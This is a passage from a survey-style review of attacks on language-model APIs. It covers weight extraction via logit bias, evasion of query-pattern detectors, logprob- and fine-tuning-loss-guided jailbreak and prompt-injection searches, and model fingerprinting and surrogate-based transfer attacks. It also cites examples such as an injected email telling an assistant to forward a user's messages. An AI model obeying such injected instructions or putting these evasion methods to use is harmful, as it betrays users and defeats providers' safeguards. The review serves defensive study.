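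A provider might instead allow only small biases. Suppose customers can lower a token's logit by exactly 1, and the API shows only the top token's logprob. The top token has a probability of 50%, and the attacker wants to know the probability p of another token. Lowering that token's logit by 1 multiplies its weight by 1/e, or about 0.37, and the other tokens' probabilities grow to fill the gap. If the top token rises to 53.4%, then

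0.5 / (1 − 0.63 · p) = 0.534

and p is about 10%. The method is imprecise for rare tokens. If p were one in a million, the top token would rise only to 50.00003%, a difference that rounding errors easily hide.

Carlini and colleagues found that this restriction reduced the attack's precision by about 17 bits. Each lost bit doubles the error, so an attacker may need more queries to make up for it. Hiding the logprobs reduced precision by only 5 bits, but the attacker then needed about 15 times as many queries.

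Forbidding customers to combine logit bias with logprobs also forces the attacker to work without logprobs. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this makes the attack about ten times as expensive, while the number of queries grows by somewhat more. At that rate, extracting the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would cost about $80,000 instead of the estimated $8,000, and a rival company could still afford that. Customers lose little, because they can still use either feature alone. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with "echo", an option that repeats the prompt in the answer. With both options on, the API had returned logprobs for every token of the prompt, so an attacker could have obtained logits at many positions from one long query.

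A provider could also limit the number of biased queries for each prompt. If a query reveals at most five logits, 1,638 queries reveal at most 8,190, too few to measure a width of 8,192. The limit could not depend on the model's real width, or anyone who found the limit could work out the width. The provider would also have to count queries across all its customers, because an attacker could open more accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn that this shared record would create significant privacy risks.

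### Noise, false dimensions and a different last layer

Adding noise to the logits makes the extracted weights less accurate, but it also makes the logprobs less useful to honest customers. In their experiments, Carlini and colleagues used the same noise each time a prompt was repeated, so that an attacker couldn't average it away. Noise does little to hide the width, as Khilar's toy model showed.

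Providers often store a model's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory, which also adds a little noise. Carlini and colleagues tried both on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the attack found the same width with the same number of queries.

Altering the scores is even less effective against someone who only wants to copy a model's behaviour. *ES Attack* (2020) describes a method that copies image classifiers using synthetic pictures. When the targets rounded their scores, the copies of three classifiers lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, and the fourth copy improved. Returning only the top few scores lowered one copy's accuracy by 11 percentage points, but two of the others improved. *D-ADD* (2025) adds that changing a classifier's scores while keeping the same top label gives almost no protection, because an attacker can ignore the scores and use the label.

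A provider can also disguise a model's width. Carlini and colleagues added false columns to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and fed random numbers into them. They made the columns perpendicular to the real ones, small enough to barely affect the model's predictions, and large enough to look real. The model then appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. This defense hides only the width, because the subspace the attacker recovers still contains the real columns.

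A new architecture could prevent the attack. Carlini and colleagues propose replacing the single matrix between the hidden vector and the logits with two matrices that have a nonlinear function between them, and making the intermediate vector longer than the vocabulary. The logits would then no longer lie in a small subspace. But with LLaMA's 32,000 tokens, the second matrix would need over a billion numbers, compared with 131 million in the last layer of the narrowest model. With 100,000 tokens, it would need over 10 billion. The provider would also have to train a new model, so this would not protect existing ones.

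### Detecting extraction from the pattern of queries

Instead of changing what the API returns, a provider can look for customers whose queries resemble an extraction attack. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed a detector for image classifiers that works in three steps:

1. For each new picture, PRADA finds the most similar earlier picture from the same customer that received the same label, and records the distance between the two.
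2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and measures how closely the rest follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.
3. If the fit falls below a threshold, it raises an alarm.

Juuti and colleagues found that the distances between an ordinary customer's pictures roughly follow a bell curve. An attack like the one by Papernot and colleagues shifts every pixel by a fixed amount, so the same distance recurs.

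They tested PRADA on classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs. The table gives the results for digits, including those for their own new attack, which alters pictures in several directions. The last column gives the estimated number of dummy queries that an attacker who knew exactly how PRADA works would have to add to hide the pattern.

| Attack | Queries the attack needs | Queries before the alarm | Dummy queries to avoid the alarm |
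|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | 10,000 | 5,560 | 79,980 |
| Papernot and colleagues | 1,600 | 120 | 14,274 |
| Juuti and colleagues | 1,600 | 130 | 4,764 |

PRADA raised no false alarms at this threshold. Hiding from it is also harder than the last column suggests. Juuti and colleagues calculated the distances the dummy queries would need without producing the pictures, and four simple methods failed when they tried to produce them.

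The traffic-sign classifier was harder to protect. PRADA missed the new attack entirely at a threshold that avoided false alarms. A stricter threshold caught the attack after 440 queries, but it also raised many false alarms on a simulated car that photographed each sign repeatedly while approaching it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) finds a similar trade-off in detectors that reject queries too much like earlier ones.

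Later attacks evaded PRADA without dummy queries. PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 synthetic pictures that *ES Attack* used against a digit classifier, and *ES Attack* also considers it too slow for commercial services. *D-ADD*, which proposes a newer detector, explains that PRADA is suited to attacks that mix real pictures with altered copies, but not to attacks such as KnockoffNets, which can query a digit classifier with ordinary pictures of clothing.

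### Attackers who adapt, and attackers with many accounts

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four detectors against attackers who adapt to them. The detectors are designed to catch someone searching for an adversarial input, not someone copying a model. Such a search involves many nearly identical queries, so the detectors reject a query too similar to an earlier one or ban the account. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced one of the four.

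The detectors worked well against most standard attacks, and one of them, Blacklight, stopped all the standard attacks that Feng and colleagues tried. But an attacker can use rejections to learn which queries are too similar to get past a detector. The researchers modified six attacks to use this information and make their queries less similar. For every combination of detector and dataset they tested, at least one modified attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. Against a classifier of everyday photographs protected by Blacklight, one attack's success rate rose from 0% to 100%, with an average of 10,551 queries. The extra queries would cost between $1 and $18 on commercial APIs.

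Feng and colleagues did not test PRADA or any other extraction detector, and their targets were image and malware classifiers. Still, an extraction detector that visibly rejects queries gives away the same kind of information. Juuti and colleagues suggest returning the second or third most likely label once PRADA raises an alarm. This would spoil the attacker's copy without revealing the detection, but an honest customer would get wrong answers after a false alarm.

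PRADA also examines each customer separately, so an attacker with enough accounts can get around it, as Juuti and colleagues acknowledge. With 1,000 accounts, the 20 million queries for ada's last layer would come to 20,000 per account. Blacklight avoids this weakness by comparing each query with those of all customers. It clears its records about once a day. Its developers estimated that an attacker who waited for each clearing would need about three years, but the modified attacks succeeded without waiting.

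The last-layer attack on a language model may be easier to spot than these attacks on classifiers, since it sends the same prompt thousands of times with different biases. Carlini and colleagues suggest looking for such patterns with ordinary abuse-detection tools but, citing Feng's results, warn that any detector would have to improve on existing ones.

### What OpenAI's newer models return

By late 2026, OpenAI's most capable model no longer returned logprobs. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which reached the API on 3 September, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature. Temperature controls how random the output is, and Carlini and colleagues had warned that it might also leak logits. The version of their attack that works without logprobs needs a temperature of zero, so it would be much harder on Astra even if the model accepted a logit bias. OpenAI does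 not state in the changelog whether it does, or whether the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna return logprobs.

OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had similar limits. In August 2025, Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts listed logprobs and logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models.

Some later models did return logprobs. In an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported getting the logprob of the chosen token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4. At first, requests for two or more alternative tokens worked only on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives, but requests to GPT-5.4-mini still failed. The failed requests returned server errors, not refusals, so the cause may have been a fault rather than a policy.

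OpenAI does not explain in the changelog why Astra lacks logprobs. Some of the developers had run their tests with reasoning switched off, which Astra does not allow. The restriction may therefore have more to do with how reasoning models work than with preventing extraction.

The evidence for Google and Anthropic is older. As of March 2024, Google had limited the use of logprobs and logit bias together, and Anthropic did not offer logit bias. Either company may have changed its API since then.

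### What customers and auditors lose

Developers use logprobs to estimate how confident a model is. A program that sorts invoices, for example, can accept a label with a 99% probability and send one with a 55% probability to a person. In another forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had moved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini had to remove logprobs from the company's requests and asked for another way to score confidence.

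Auditors use a model's outputs to check whether a provider is running the model it claims to sell. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2024 audit of nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. On 11 of 31 services, the outputs differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. The auditors could detect this from text alone because the original weights were public. Customers of a closed model have no such reference, so they can only check whether the service's answers have changed over time.

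Checking which model a service runs is not straightforward, even with logprobs, which carry more information than text. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that text-based tests need many queries, while small numerical differences between computers can distort the results of tests based on logprobs. The signatures proposed by Finlayson and colleagues could identify a closed model, but they rely on the same logits as the last-layer attack, so restrictions that block the attack also make the signatures harder to read. Hardware and cryptographic methods could prove which model a service runs, but only with the provider's cooperation.

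Researchers also use logprobs to test whether a text was in a model's training data, which could be important to an author whose book a company had used without permission. But Zhou and colleagues cite a large evaluation in which such tests did barely better than chance on data from a model's initial training, so losing them would matter less than it might seem.

The last-layer attack is a good reason to stop the logit bias a customer sets from affecting logprobs, but a weak reason to withdraw logprobs altogether. Once the bias no longer affects them, the top few logprobs reveal almost nothing about the layer, and no one has shown that knowing the layer helps with a later attack. Withdrawing logprobs also takes away a tool that developers and auditors already use.

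## Training loss and token probabilities as guides for an attack

Attackers can also use logprobs directly, without recovering any weights or training a copy. They can repeatedly alter an input and keep only the changes that make the wrong answer more likely, just as a spammer could reword an email until its spam score fell.

### A search that needs only a score

The usual score is the loss on an output that the attacker has chosen. For an input x and a chosen output with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss adds up the negative logarithms of the tokens' probabilities:

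L(x) = −Σ_i ln P(y_i | x, y₁, …, y_{i−1})

The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce the chosen output, and it grows as that output becomes less likely.

Suppose a model reads hotel reviews and answers with a rating. It gives one review "two stars", but the attacker wants "five stars" and tries three small changes to its wording. The probabilities are invented.

| Version of the review | Probability of "five" | Probability of "stars" after "five" | Loss |
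|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.5 | 4.61 |
| Change A | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5.30 |
| Change B | 0.06 | 0.5 | 3.51 |
| Change C | 0.04 | 0.6 | 3.73 |

All four versions still get two stars, so an attacker who sees only the text can't tell which change helped most. The losses show that it was change B. The attacker keeps B, tries further changes and repeats the process. Once the loss falls below 0.69, the model gives "five stars" a probability of more than 50%.

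This search does not use the gradient, which is only a rough guide for text anyway. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the gradient matters on Vicuna 7B, a downloadable model. It started from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a standard white-box method that uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and the loss to choose among them. Concentrating on one position in the text at a time halved the number of queries the method needed. A version that also drew replacements at random, instead of using the gradient, still beat the original method by about 30%.

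### Searches guided by token probabilities

Hayase and colleagues then attacked a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, trying to make it produce 574 harmful texts from a public collection word for word. This is harder than getting a model to comply with a harmful request, because every token has to match. They reconstructed the loss from logprobs and logit bias, much as Carlini and colleagues had reconstructed the last layer. They used a downloadable model, Mistral 7B, to shortlist candidates.

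The attack succeeded for 79.6% of texts when it could spend up to 10 cents on each, and for 86.0% when it could spend up to 20 cents. The starting prompt worked for 28% before any search, so the search added 58 percentage points at the 20-cent limit. The search needed a good starting prompt. When Hayase and colleagues began with random tokens instead, they succeeded for only 2 of the first 20 texts.

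The researchers compared the search with plain transfer only on downloadable models. Inputs prepared entirely on Vicuna 13B never made Vicuna 7B produce the intended text. When the search could also query Vicuna 7B for its loss, it succeeded 38.8% of the time. The gain is large, but the two attacks had very different query limits. The transfer attack sent no queries during its search, while the query-based attack was allowed nearly 400 times as many queries as the attack on GPT-3.5.

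OpenAI also offered a moderation service that scored any text for each category of harmful content, so an attacker did not need to reconstruct anything. Hayase and colleagues used these scores to find a single string that helped harmful texts avoid being flagged. When they added it to 554 harmful texts they had not used in the search, the service failed to flag 99.2% of them. The service had failed to flag about 34% of the whole collection even without the string.

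*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used logprobs for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer a request it should refuse. The attack combined a hand-written prompt with a random search for extra text that made the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The paper tested 50 harmful requests and counted an attempt as successful only if GPT-4, as judge, gave the answer the highest possible score.

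| Model | Hand-written prompt alone | With search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% | 68 points |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 28 points |

The differences probably overstate how much the logprobs helped. The search made many attempts at each request and often started from text that had worked on an easier request. Andriushchenko and colleagues don't report a search guided by meaningless scores, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the logprobs and how much from repeated attempts. On GPT-4o, rewriting the prompt by hand mattered more than the search. Their general prompt never worked on that model, but a version written for GPT-4o worked 72% of the time.

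Anthropic's models returned no logprobs, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run the search on them. But text they had found using GPT-4 Turbo worked for all 50 requests on Claude 3 Sonnet, though for none on Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's API also let customers write the beginning of the model's answer. Using this feature without any search, the researchers reported success on every request for all the Claude models they tested, although the judge wrongly counted some failures on Claude 2.1 as successes.

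These results are now mainly of historical interest. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that OpenAI's change to logit bias made attacks like Hayase's ineffective. Hayase and colleagues say their attack was still possible in May 2024 but much more expensive. The change did not stop Andriushchenko's search, which needed only the logprobs of the 20 most likely tokens, but GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs. Neither team tested a model released after mid-2024.

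### Prompt injection

In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found a substitute for logprobs in Google's fine-tuning service and used it for prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model processes for somebody else. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the latest email, which is from a stranger, and the assistant obeys an instruction in it to forward the user's other messages. The model receives the request and the email as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates instructions from data.

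The user here is the victim, not the attacker as in a jailbreak. Zhou and colleagues call this indirect injection. In direct injection, a user overrides the instructions of the company that built the application. Injection is more dangerous when the model can take actions as well as write text. Zhou and colleagues cite a test in which indirect injections succeeded 24% of the time against a GPT-4 assistant that could use tools.

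### What Google's fine-tuning service reported

Customers who fine-tuned Gemini uploaded inputs paired with the answers they wanted. For each training step, the service reported a loss, which measured how far the model's answers were from the desired ones. An attacker could choose both the input and the answer, and so use the loss to measure how close any input came to producing any output. Logprobs are less flexible because an API usually returns them only for the most likely tokens.

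The researchers had to overcome three obstacles. The first was that fine-tuning changes the model, so the losses might differ from the original model's. They used training steps so small that the model stayed practically the same. When they made the steps even smaller, the reported losses did not change.

Google also did not explain how it calculated the loss. Labunets and colleagues compared it with the average logprobs that Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, returned for the same prompts. They assumed that both services ran the same model. The results fitted a simple formula:

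reported loss = L(x) + K(x)

Here L(x) is the loss the attacker wants and K(x) is an unknown amount that depends only on the input. Because K(x) varies between inputs, the reported loss sometimes ranks a worse candidate first. These errors matter less when the chosen output is long, because L(x) is then much larger than K(x). To test short outputs, the researchers compared ten slightly altered versions of each of three trivia questions, and repeated the test 100 times with new alterations. The version with the lowest reported loss was usually among the best few when ranked by logprobs.

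The third obstacle was that the service shuffled the examples before training, so the researchers could not tell which loss belonged to which input. The shuffled order was the same for every upload of a given size, so they inferred it from examples whose losses they could rank in advance. They got only 7% to 8% of the positions wrong.

They could then search much as the attacker does in the hotel example. Each injection took 90 fine-tuning requests with 1,000 candidates scored per request, or 90,000 scores in total.

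### Results on Gemini

Labunets and colleagues used 40 indirect injections from PurpleLlama, a public benchmark by Meta. Each contains a human-written instruction to the model, such as to misreport a document's conclusions or send the user to a phishing site. The researchers left each instruction unchanged and searched for extra tokens to place around it. GPT-4o judged the answers by stricter rules than the benchmark's own, under which an attack failed if the answer alerted the user to the hidden instruction.

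They also repeated the search with random numbers in place of the reported losses. The random search shows how much an attacker can achieve just by trying many versions, and any improvement beyond that comes from using the reported losses. The table includes tests of the finished injections on other Gemini models.

| Prepared on | Tested on | Original injection | Random search | Search guided by loss | Gain from the loss |
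|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% | 20.7 points |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% | 21.5 points |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% | 11.0 points |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% | 10.5 points |
| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 4.0 points |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 0.5 points |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% | 5.0 points |
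| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% | 3.5 points |

The loss added about 21 points on the two models that the researchers attacked directly. If the attack were compared only with the original injections, the gain would seem to be 38 to 40 points. The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo have only that comparison, so the true gain from logprobs on those models may also be much smaller than 58 or 68 points.

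The random search did surprisingly well partly because the researchers reported the best version of each injection from 45 rounds, while the original had only one version. The guided search had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two searches is fair in this respect. With only 40 injections, the standard error of each 21-point gain could be as high as 10 or 11 points, but the result was almost the same on both models.

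However, a guided search took about 15 hours per injection on 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash, while a random search took 15 minutes. The guided search was slow mostly because the attacker had to wait for the fine-tuning service. An attacker could have run 60 random searches on 1.0 Pro in the time of one guided search. Labunets and colleagues did not test this, but the random search on 1.0 Pro barely improved after its first rounds, which suggests that more attempts would have added little.

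Google did not charge for fine-tuning at the time, so the attacker paid only for testing the results, and all the attacks together cost less than $10. Time was the greater obstacle, since the 40 attacks on 1.5 Flash would take 100 days if run one after another. Labunets and colleagues found that requests ran more slowly when sent in parallel from one account, but noted that an attacker could use several accounts.

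When the researchers moved the injections to other Gemini models, success rates stayed high, but the guided search lost most of its advantage over random search. On 2.0 Flash, injections from the random search worked almost as often as those from the guided search. Labunets and colleagues suggest that this newer model may be better at following instructions, including injected ones. An attacker who can fine-tune only a related model would therefore benefit much less from the training loss.

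The attack also worked better for some purposes than for others. It got the models to send users to a phishing site for a password reset about 20% of the time on 1.0 Pro and 10% on 1.5 Flash. In tests where the models had to report the output of a piece of code, it succeeded 80% of the time on 1.0 Pro and 40% on 1.5 Flash.

Google had earlier reported much lower success rates for its own search for attacks on Gemini 1.5. Despite 15 million queries and internal access, the search got the model to reveal sensitive information at most 9% of the time. But Google was looking for a single text that would work in many situations, while Labunets and colleagues prepared a separate text for each and tested the models through an API rather than in a finished product. Google's Gemini app removes suspicious links from summaries, which might stop a phishing attack even after the model has followed the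 attacker's instructions.

### Google's response

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the attack on 18 November 2024. In early April 2025, Google raised the minimum size of a training step and made the service process at least four examples together. It told the researchers that customers could no longer match losses to individual inputs. Publicly, Google pointed to its existing safeguards and internal testing against prompt injection but did not respond directly to the technique, according to Android Authority.

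Labunets and colleagues do not report testing the attack after the change. Even a complete fix would not have stopped the random search, which does not use the loss and worked 61% of the time on 1.0 Pro and 44% on 1.5 Flash.

The service closed soon afterwards, in May 2025, when Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash-001, the last model that customers could fine-tune through the Gemini API. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, a notice still online in April 2026, directed customers to Vertex AI and said Google planned to bring the feature back. Google gave the model's retirement as the reason and did not mention the attack. In a forum thread, *Gemini-1.5-flash-001-tuning is not found for API version v1beta*, a developer complained that customers could no longer use models they had already tuned.

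The published attack therefore no longer works on the Gemini API, but other fine-tuning services may leak similar information. Labunets and colleagues compared the limits that several providers set and concluded that some did not rule out such an attack, or had not in the past. They demonstrated the attack only on Gemini, and in April 2025 they could not recheck the limits on Vertex AI. OpenAI had tightened its own limit around January 2025, before they had prepared a report for the company, and they do not know why it did so.

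### Why providers cannot simply hide the loss

Honest customers also need the training loss that guides the attack. They watch it while fine-tuning a model to see whether training is working, and change the settings if it stops falling. Small steps often make training more stable, and the best step size depends on how much data the customer has. A provider that hides the loss or forbids small steps makes the service worse for these customers.

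Attackers are also difficult to identify. Labunets and colleagues say their requests looked no different to Google from ordinary fine-tuning. A provider can scan uploads for harmful content, but an injection may contain only an instruction to misstate a paper's conclusion, which is not harmful in itself. Shuffling the examples differently each time would slow the attack without preventing it.

Labunets and colleagues conclude that restricting the settings is unlikely to be a general solution, because it makes the service less useful. But neither they nor Google published any measurement of how much the April 2025 limits hurt customers. Developers usually want to know whether the loss is falling across many examples, while an attacker needs the loss for each input separately and a model that barely changes. A provider may therefore be able to block the attack and still show developers most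 of what they need.

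## Attacks prepared on a related or copied language model

A search guided by logprobs or a training loss needs many queries to the target. An attacker can avoid most of them by preparing the attack on a surrogate model, but must first find out which model the target is or train a copy of it.

### Identifying the model behind an application

Many companies build chatbots on another developer's model without saying which one. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a tool that identifies the model from its answers to eight queries. The idea comes from network security, where a program can infer a computer's operating system from how it replies to unusual data.

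Asking a chatbot for its name is unreliable. The company may have instructed the model to give a false name, and some models get their own name wrong because their developers trained them on other models' answers. OpenChat 3.5, for example, identified itself as ChatGPT.

A query is useful for identifying a model if different models answer it differently, but the same model answers it similarly whatever instructions the company has added. Pasquini and colleagues used several kinds, including questions about the model's origin, requests it should refuse, ethical questions and text that mixes languages. Requests it should refuse are useful because models word their refusals differently, and a company's instructions seldom change the wording. Even a false answer helps if only one model gives it. The researchers collected about 50 queries and searched for the eight that worked best together.

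To train the tool, they simulated applications built on 42 models, including six closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave each model 75 setups with different instructions and degrees of randomness, some of which also added retrieved documents to the prompt. They then trained a small neural network to recognise each model from its answers, and tested it with instructions that had not appeared in training.

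A second version of the tool stores a signature for each model, so users can add new models without retraining the network.

| Version of the tool | Queries | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among 42 models it was trained on | 3 | 90% |
| Chooses among 42 models it was trained on | 8 | 95.3% |
| Compares signatures, trained on the model | 8 | 91.1% |
| Compares signatures, not trained on the model | 8 | 81.3% |

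The last row is the best guide to how the tool would do on a model released after the tool was trained. The first version did worst on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mainly because it confused the model with close relatives such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it.

Tracing a fine-tuned model to its parent is much harder. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on 22 fine-tuned models. LLMmap's first guess was right for 5, and its top three guesses included the parent for 11. An attacker who relied on the first guess would usually download the wrong model.

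Pasquini and colleagues also tested a defence in which the application looked for answers that mentioned a model's name or contained a typical refusal, and replaced them with a fixed sentence or another model's answer. This cut the tool's accuracy by more than half, but an attacker who switched to other kinds of query did about as well as before. An attacker could also reach 90% accuracy by sending enough ordinary requests that no company can refuse, such as to summarise a paragraph.

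### From a name to an attack

If an application runs a downloadable model, the attacker can download it too and use its gradients to search for an attack. If the application runs a closed model, the attacker can search through the model developer's API. The company that built the application then sees only the finished attack and the eight queries used to identify the model, though the model's developer may notice the search.

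Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated the whole sequence on an application they ran themselves. LLMmap correctly identified the application's model as Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The researchers prepared a prompt injection on their own copy of the model and placed it in a web page. When the application retrieved the page, its answer contained the message they had injected.

This single demonstration does not show how much identifying the model helped, because the researchers did not report a success rate or try an injection prepared without knowing the model. The attacker also had the exact target model. A related model can be much less useful, as Hayase and colleagues found when they transferred attacks between two sizes of Vicuna.

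Sometimes only part of a model is secret. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2021) extracted a private final layer that sat on top of a public encoder, a model that turns text into a vector. The principle is the one that Tramèr and colleagues used on logistic regressions. Suppose the service sorts texts into classes and returns probabilities. If g(x) is the encoder's vector for text x, then for any class i

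ln(p_i / p_1) = (w_i − w_1) · g(x) + (β_i − β_1)

The attacker can calculate g(x) on their own computer, so the equation is linear in the unknown weights and constants. If the encoder has a width of 768, the attacker can find them for all classes with 769 suitable queries. The attacker then has every layer from the input to the output and can compute the full gradient, which Carlini and colleagues did not have for ada.

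The equations are exact only if the company left the encoder unchanged. If it fine-tuned the encoder as well, the attacker can still start from the public version and train a copy on the service's answers. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) did this with BERT, generally using as many queries as the target had training examples, and its copies were highly accurate.

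### Copying one ability of ChatGPT

In 2023, Birch and colleagues applied this kind of copying to ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. Their method, Model Leeching, transfers one ability of a large model to a small one. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), a survey, lists its four stages:

1. Design prompts for the chosen task.
2. Collect the target's answers.
3. Train a small model on them.
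4. Look for attacks on the small model, to which the attacker has unlimited access.

*Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks* (2020) had already copied a question-answering model and prepared attacks on the copy.

The survey concludes that copying a model and then attacking it is easy. However, the small model may have had the same weaknesses before it learned anything from ChatGPT. To measure how much extraction helps, researchers have to prepare the same attacks on the small model before and after this training. A copy of only one ability might help an attacker find questions that ChatGPT gets wrong, but it has had little chance to learn when ChatGPT refuses a request.

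ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo is now several generations old, but researchers still copy single abilities of language models. *JudgeStealer* (2026), which cites Model Leeching, copies a model's ability to judge answers. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues still listed combining several attack techniques as a research gap.

### Models that represent prompts in similar ways

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), originally titled *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studies when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. It tests 20 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. All were downloadable, so none of the targets was a closed model.

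To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded an internal vector for each prompt. They then listed the 100 prompts whose vectors were closest to it, and compared the two models' lists:

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either model

Suppose we compare only three neighbours per prompt. For a question about bread, the nearest neighbours in one model are questions about cake, pizza and soup, and in the other they are questions about cake, pizza and ovens. The two lists share two of four different neighbours, so the similarity for this prompt is 0.5. Because the measure compares lists rather than vectors, it also works for models of different widths.

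Angell and colleagues applied 33 published jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. Each model answered every input ten times, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful they were. The researchers measured an input's strength on the first model by its average score and counted it as successful on the second model if its best score was at least 0.5. Repetition mattered because the scores for nearly one in five inputs ranged all the way from 0 to 1.

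For each pair of models, the researchers calculated how well an input's strength on one predicted its success on the other. They used AUROC, the probability that an input that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Strength was a good predictor for every pair of very similar models, but for less similar pairs it was sometimes good and sometimes poor.

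The 2025 version plots this relationship without giving a correlation coefficient. The trend was clearest among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of these, giving 15 pairs. Three of the six were 70-billion-parameter Llama models, so similarity is hard to separate from common ancestry. Angell and colleagues also took the internal vectors from the network depth that best predicted success, which may make the relationship look stronger than it is. A high AUROC means that the attacker can tell which jailbreaks are more likely to transfer, not that most of them do.

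### Training a surrogate on harmless answers

Angell and colleagues directly tested whether making two models more similar would help an attacker, since a correlation does not show this. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model, the student, on the answers that the other, the target, gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that it would not lose its safety training. The training data included none of the target's responses to harmful requests.

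Distilling the target, Gemma 2 27B, into the student, Qwen 2.5 14B, raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Most of the increase came early in training. Distillation between models of the same family barely changed their similarity, which the researchers had expected because such models often share training data.

In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the distilled student worked better on the target than jailbreaks that were strong on the same model before distillation. This was true of both published jailbreaks and new ones that the researchers found using the students' gradients. The comparison comes close to directly measuring the gain from extraction, but the researchers did not give the undistilled model 52,000 queries to use in another way, such as a direct search.

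Two other explanations could account for part of the improvement. Training changes which jailbreaks are strong on the student, so the "before" and "after" results cover different sets of inputs. Harmless answers from any model, not just the target, might also have produced some of the improvement. The 2025 version does not test this by training a student on answers from an unrelated model, though Wallace and colleagues included a similar control in their translation study.

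If the result holds for closed models, their providers could have trouble detecting preparation for an attack. A filter for harmful requests would not flag the 52,000 instructions, and a provider looking for large distillation campaigns might overlook them. Attackers could train a surrogate on a closed model's answers, but they could not check whether its internal vectors were becoming more like the target's, because the similarity measure needs internal vectors from both models.

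### Pictures that worked on only one model

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports much less success with pictures. The researchers tested more than 40 downloadable models that accept pictures and text. In these models, a vision network turns the picture into vectors, and a connector converts these into vectors the language model can use. The researchers used gradients to find a picture that would make a model answer many different harmful requests.

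The researchers always found a picture that worked on the model they attacked, usually in fewer than 500 steps. But in the main test, these pictures failed on every other model, even those that shared a vision network or a language model with the attacked one. A picture prepared on eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

The researchers then tested when a picture prepared on one model would also work on another. They started several models from identical weights and varied one detail of their training. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and helpful the answers were, and the picture scored about 87.5% on the model it was prepared on.

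| Difference between the target and the attacked model | Score without the attack | Score with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Additional training data | about 15% | 40% to 60% |
| Three passes through the same data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |

In a third variant, the connector was trained first and then trained together with the language model, instead of both being trained together from the start. The picture did not transfer to this model at all.

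Pictures prepared on eight nearly identical models did succeed on a ninth, with scores close to the maximum, except when the ninth was the one with different training stages. An outsider attacking a closed model would rarely have eight near-copies of it. Schaeffer and colleagues did not attack any closed models, and they stress that their failures do not rule out transferable pictures.

### Why words transferred more easily

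To explain why some attacks transfer between models and others don't, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that two models can behave identically while storing information differently. A change to the input would then affect both models, but a change to one model's internal vectors may not have the same effect on the other.

For example, suppose two networks calculate the same two numbers, a and b, from an input, and both return a as their score. The first stores them as (a, b) and the second as (b, a). An altered input that raises a by 1 raises both scores by 1. But adding 1 to the first stored number in each network changes only the first network's score, because the second network stores b there.

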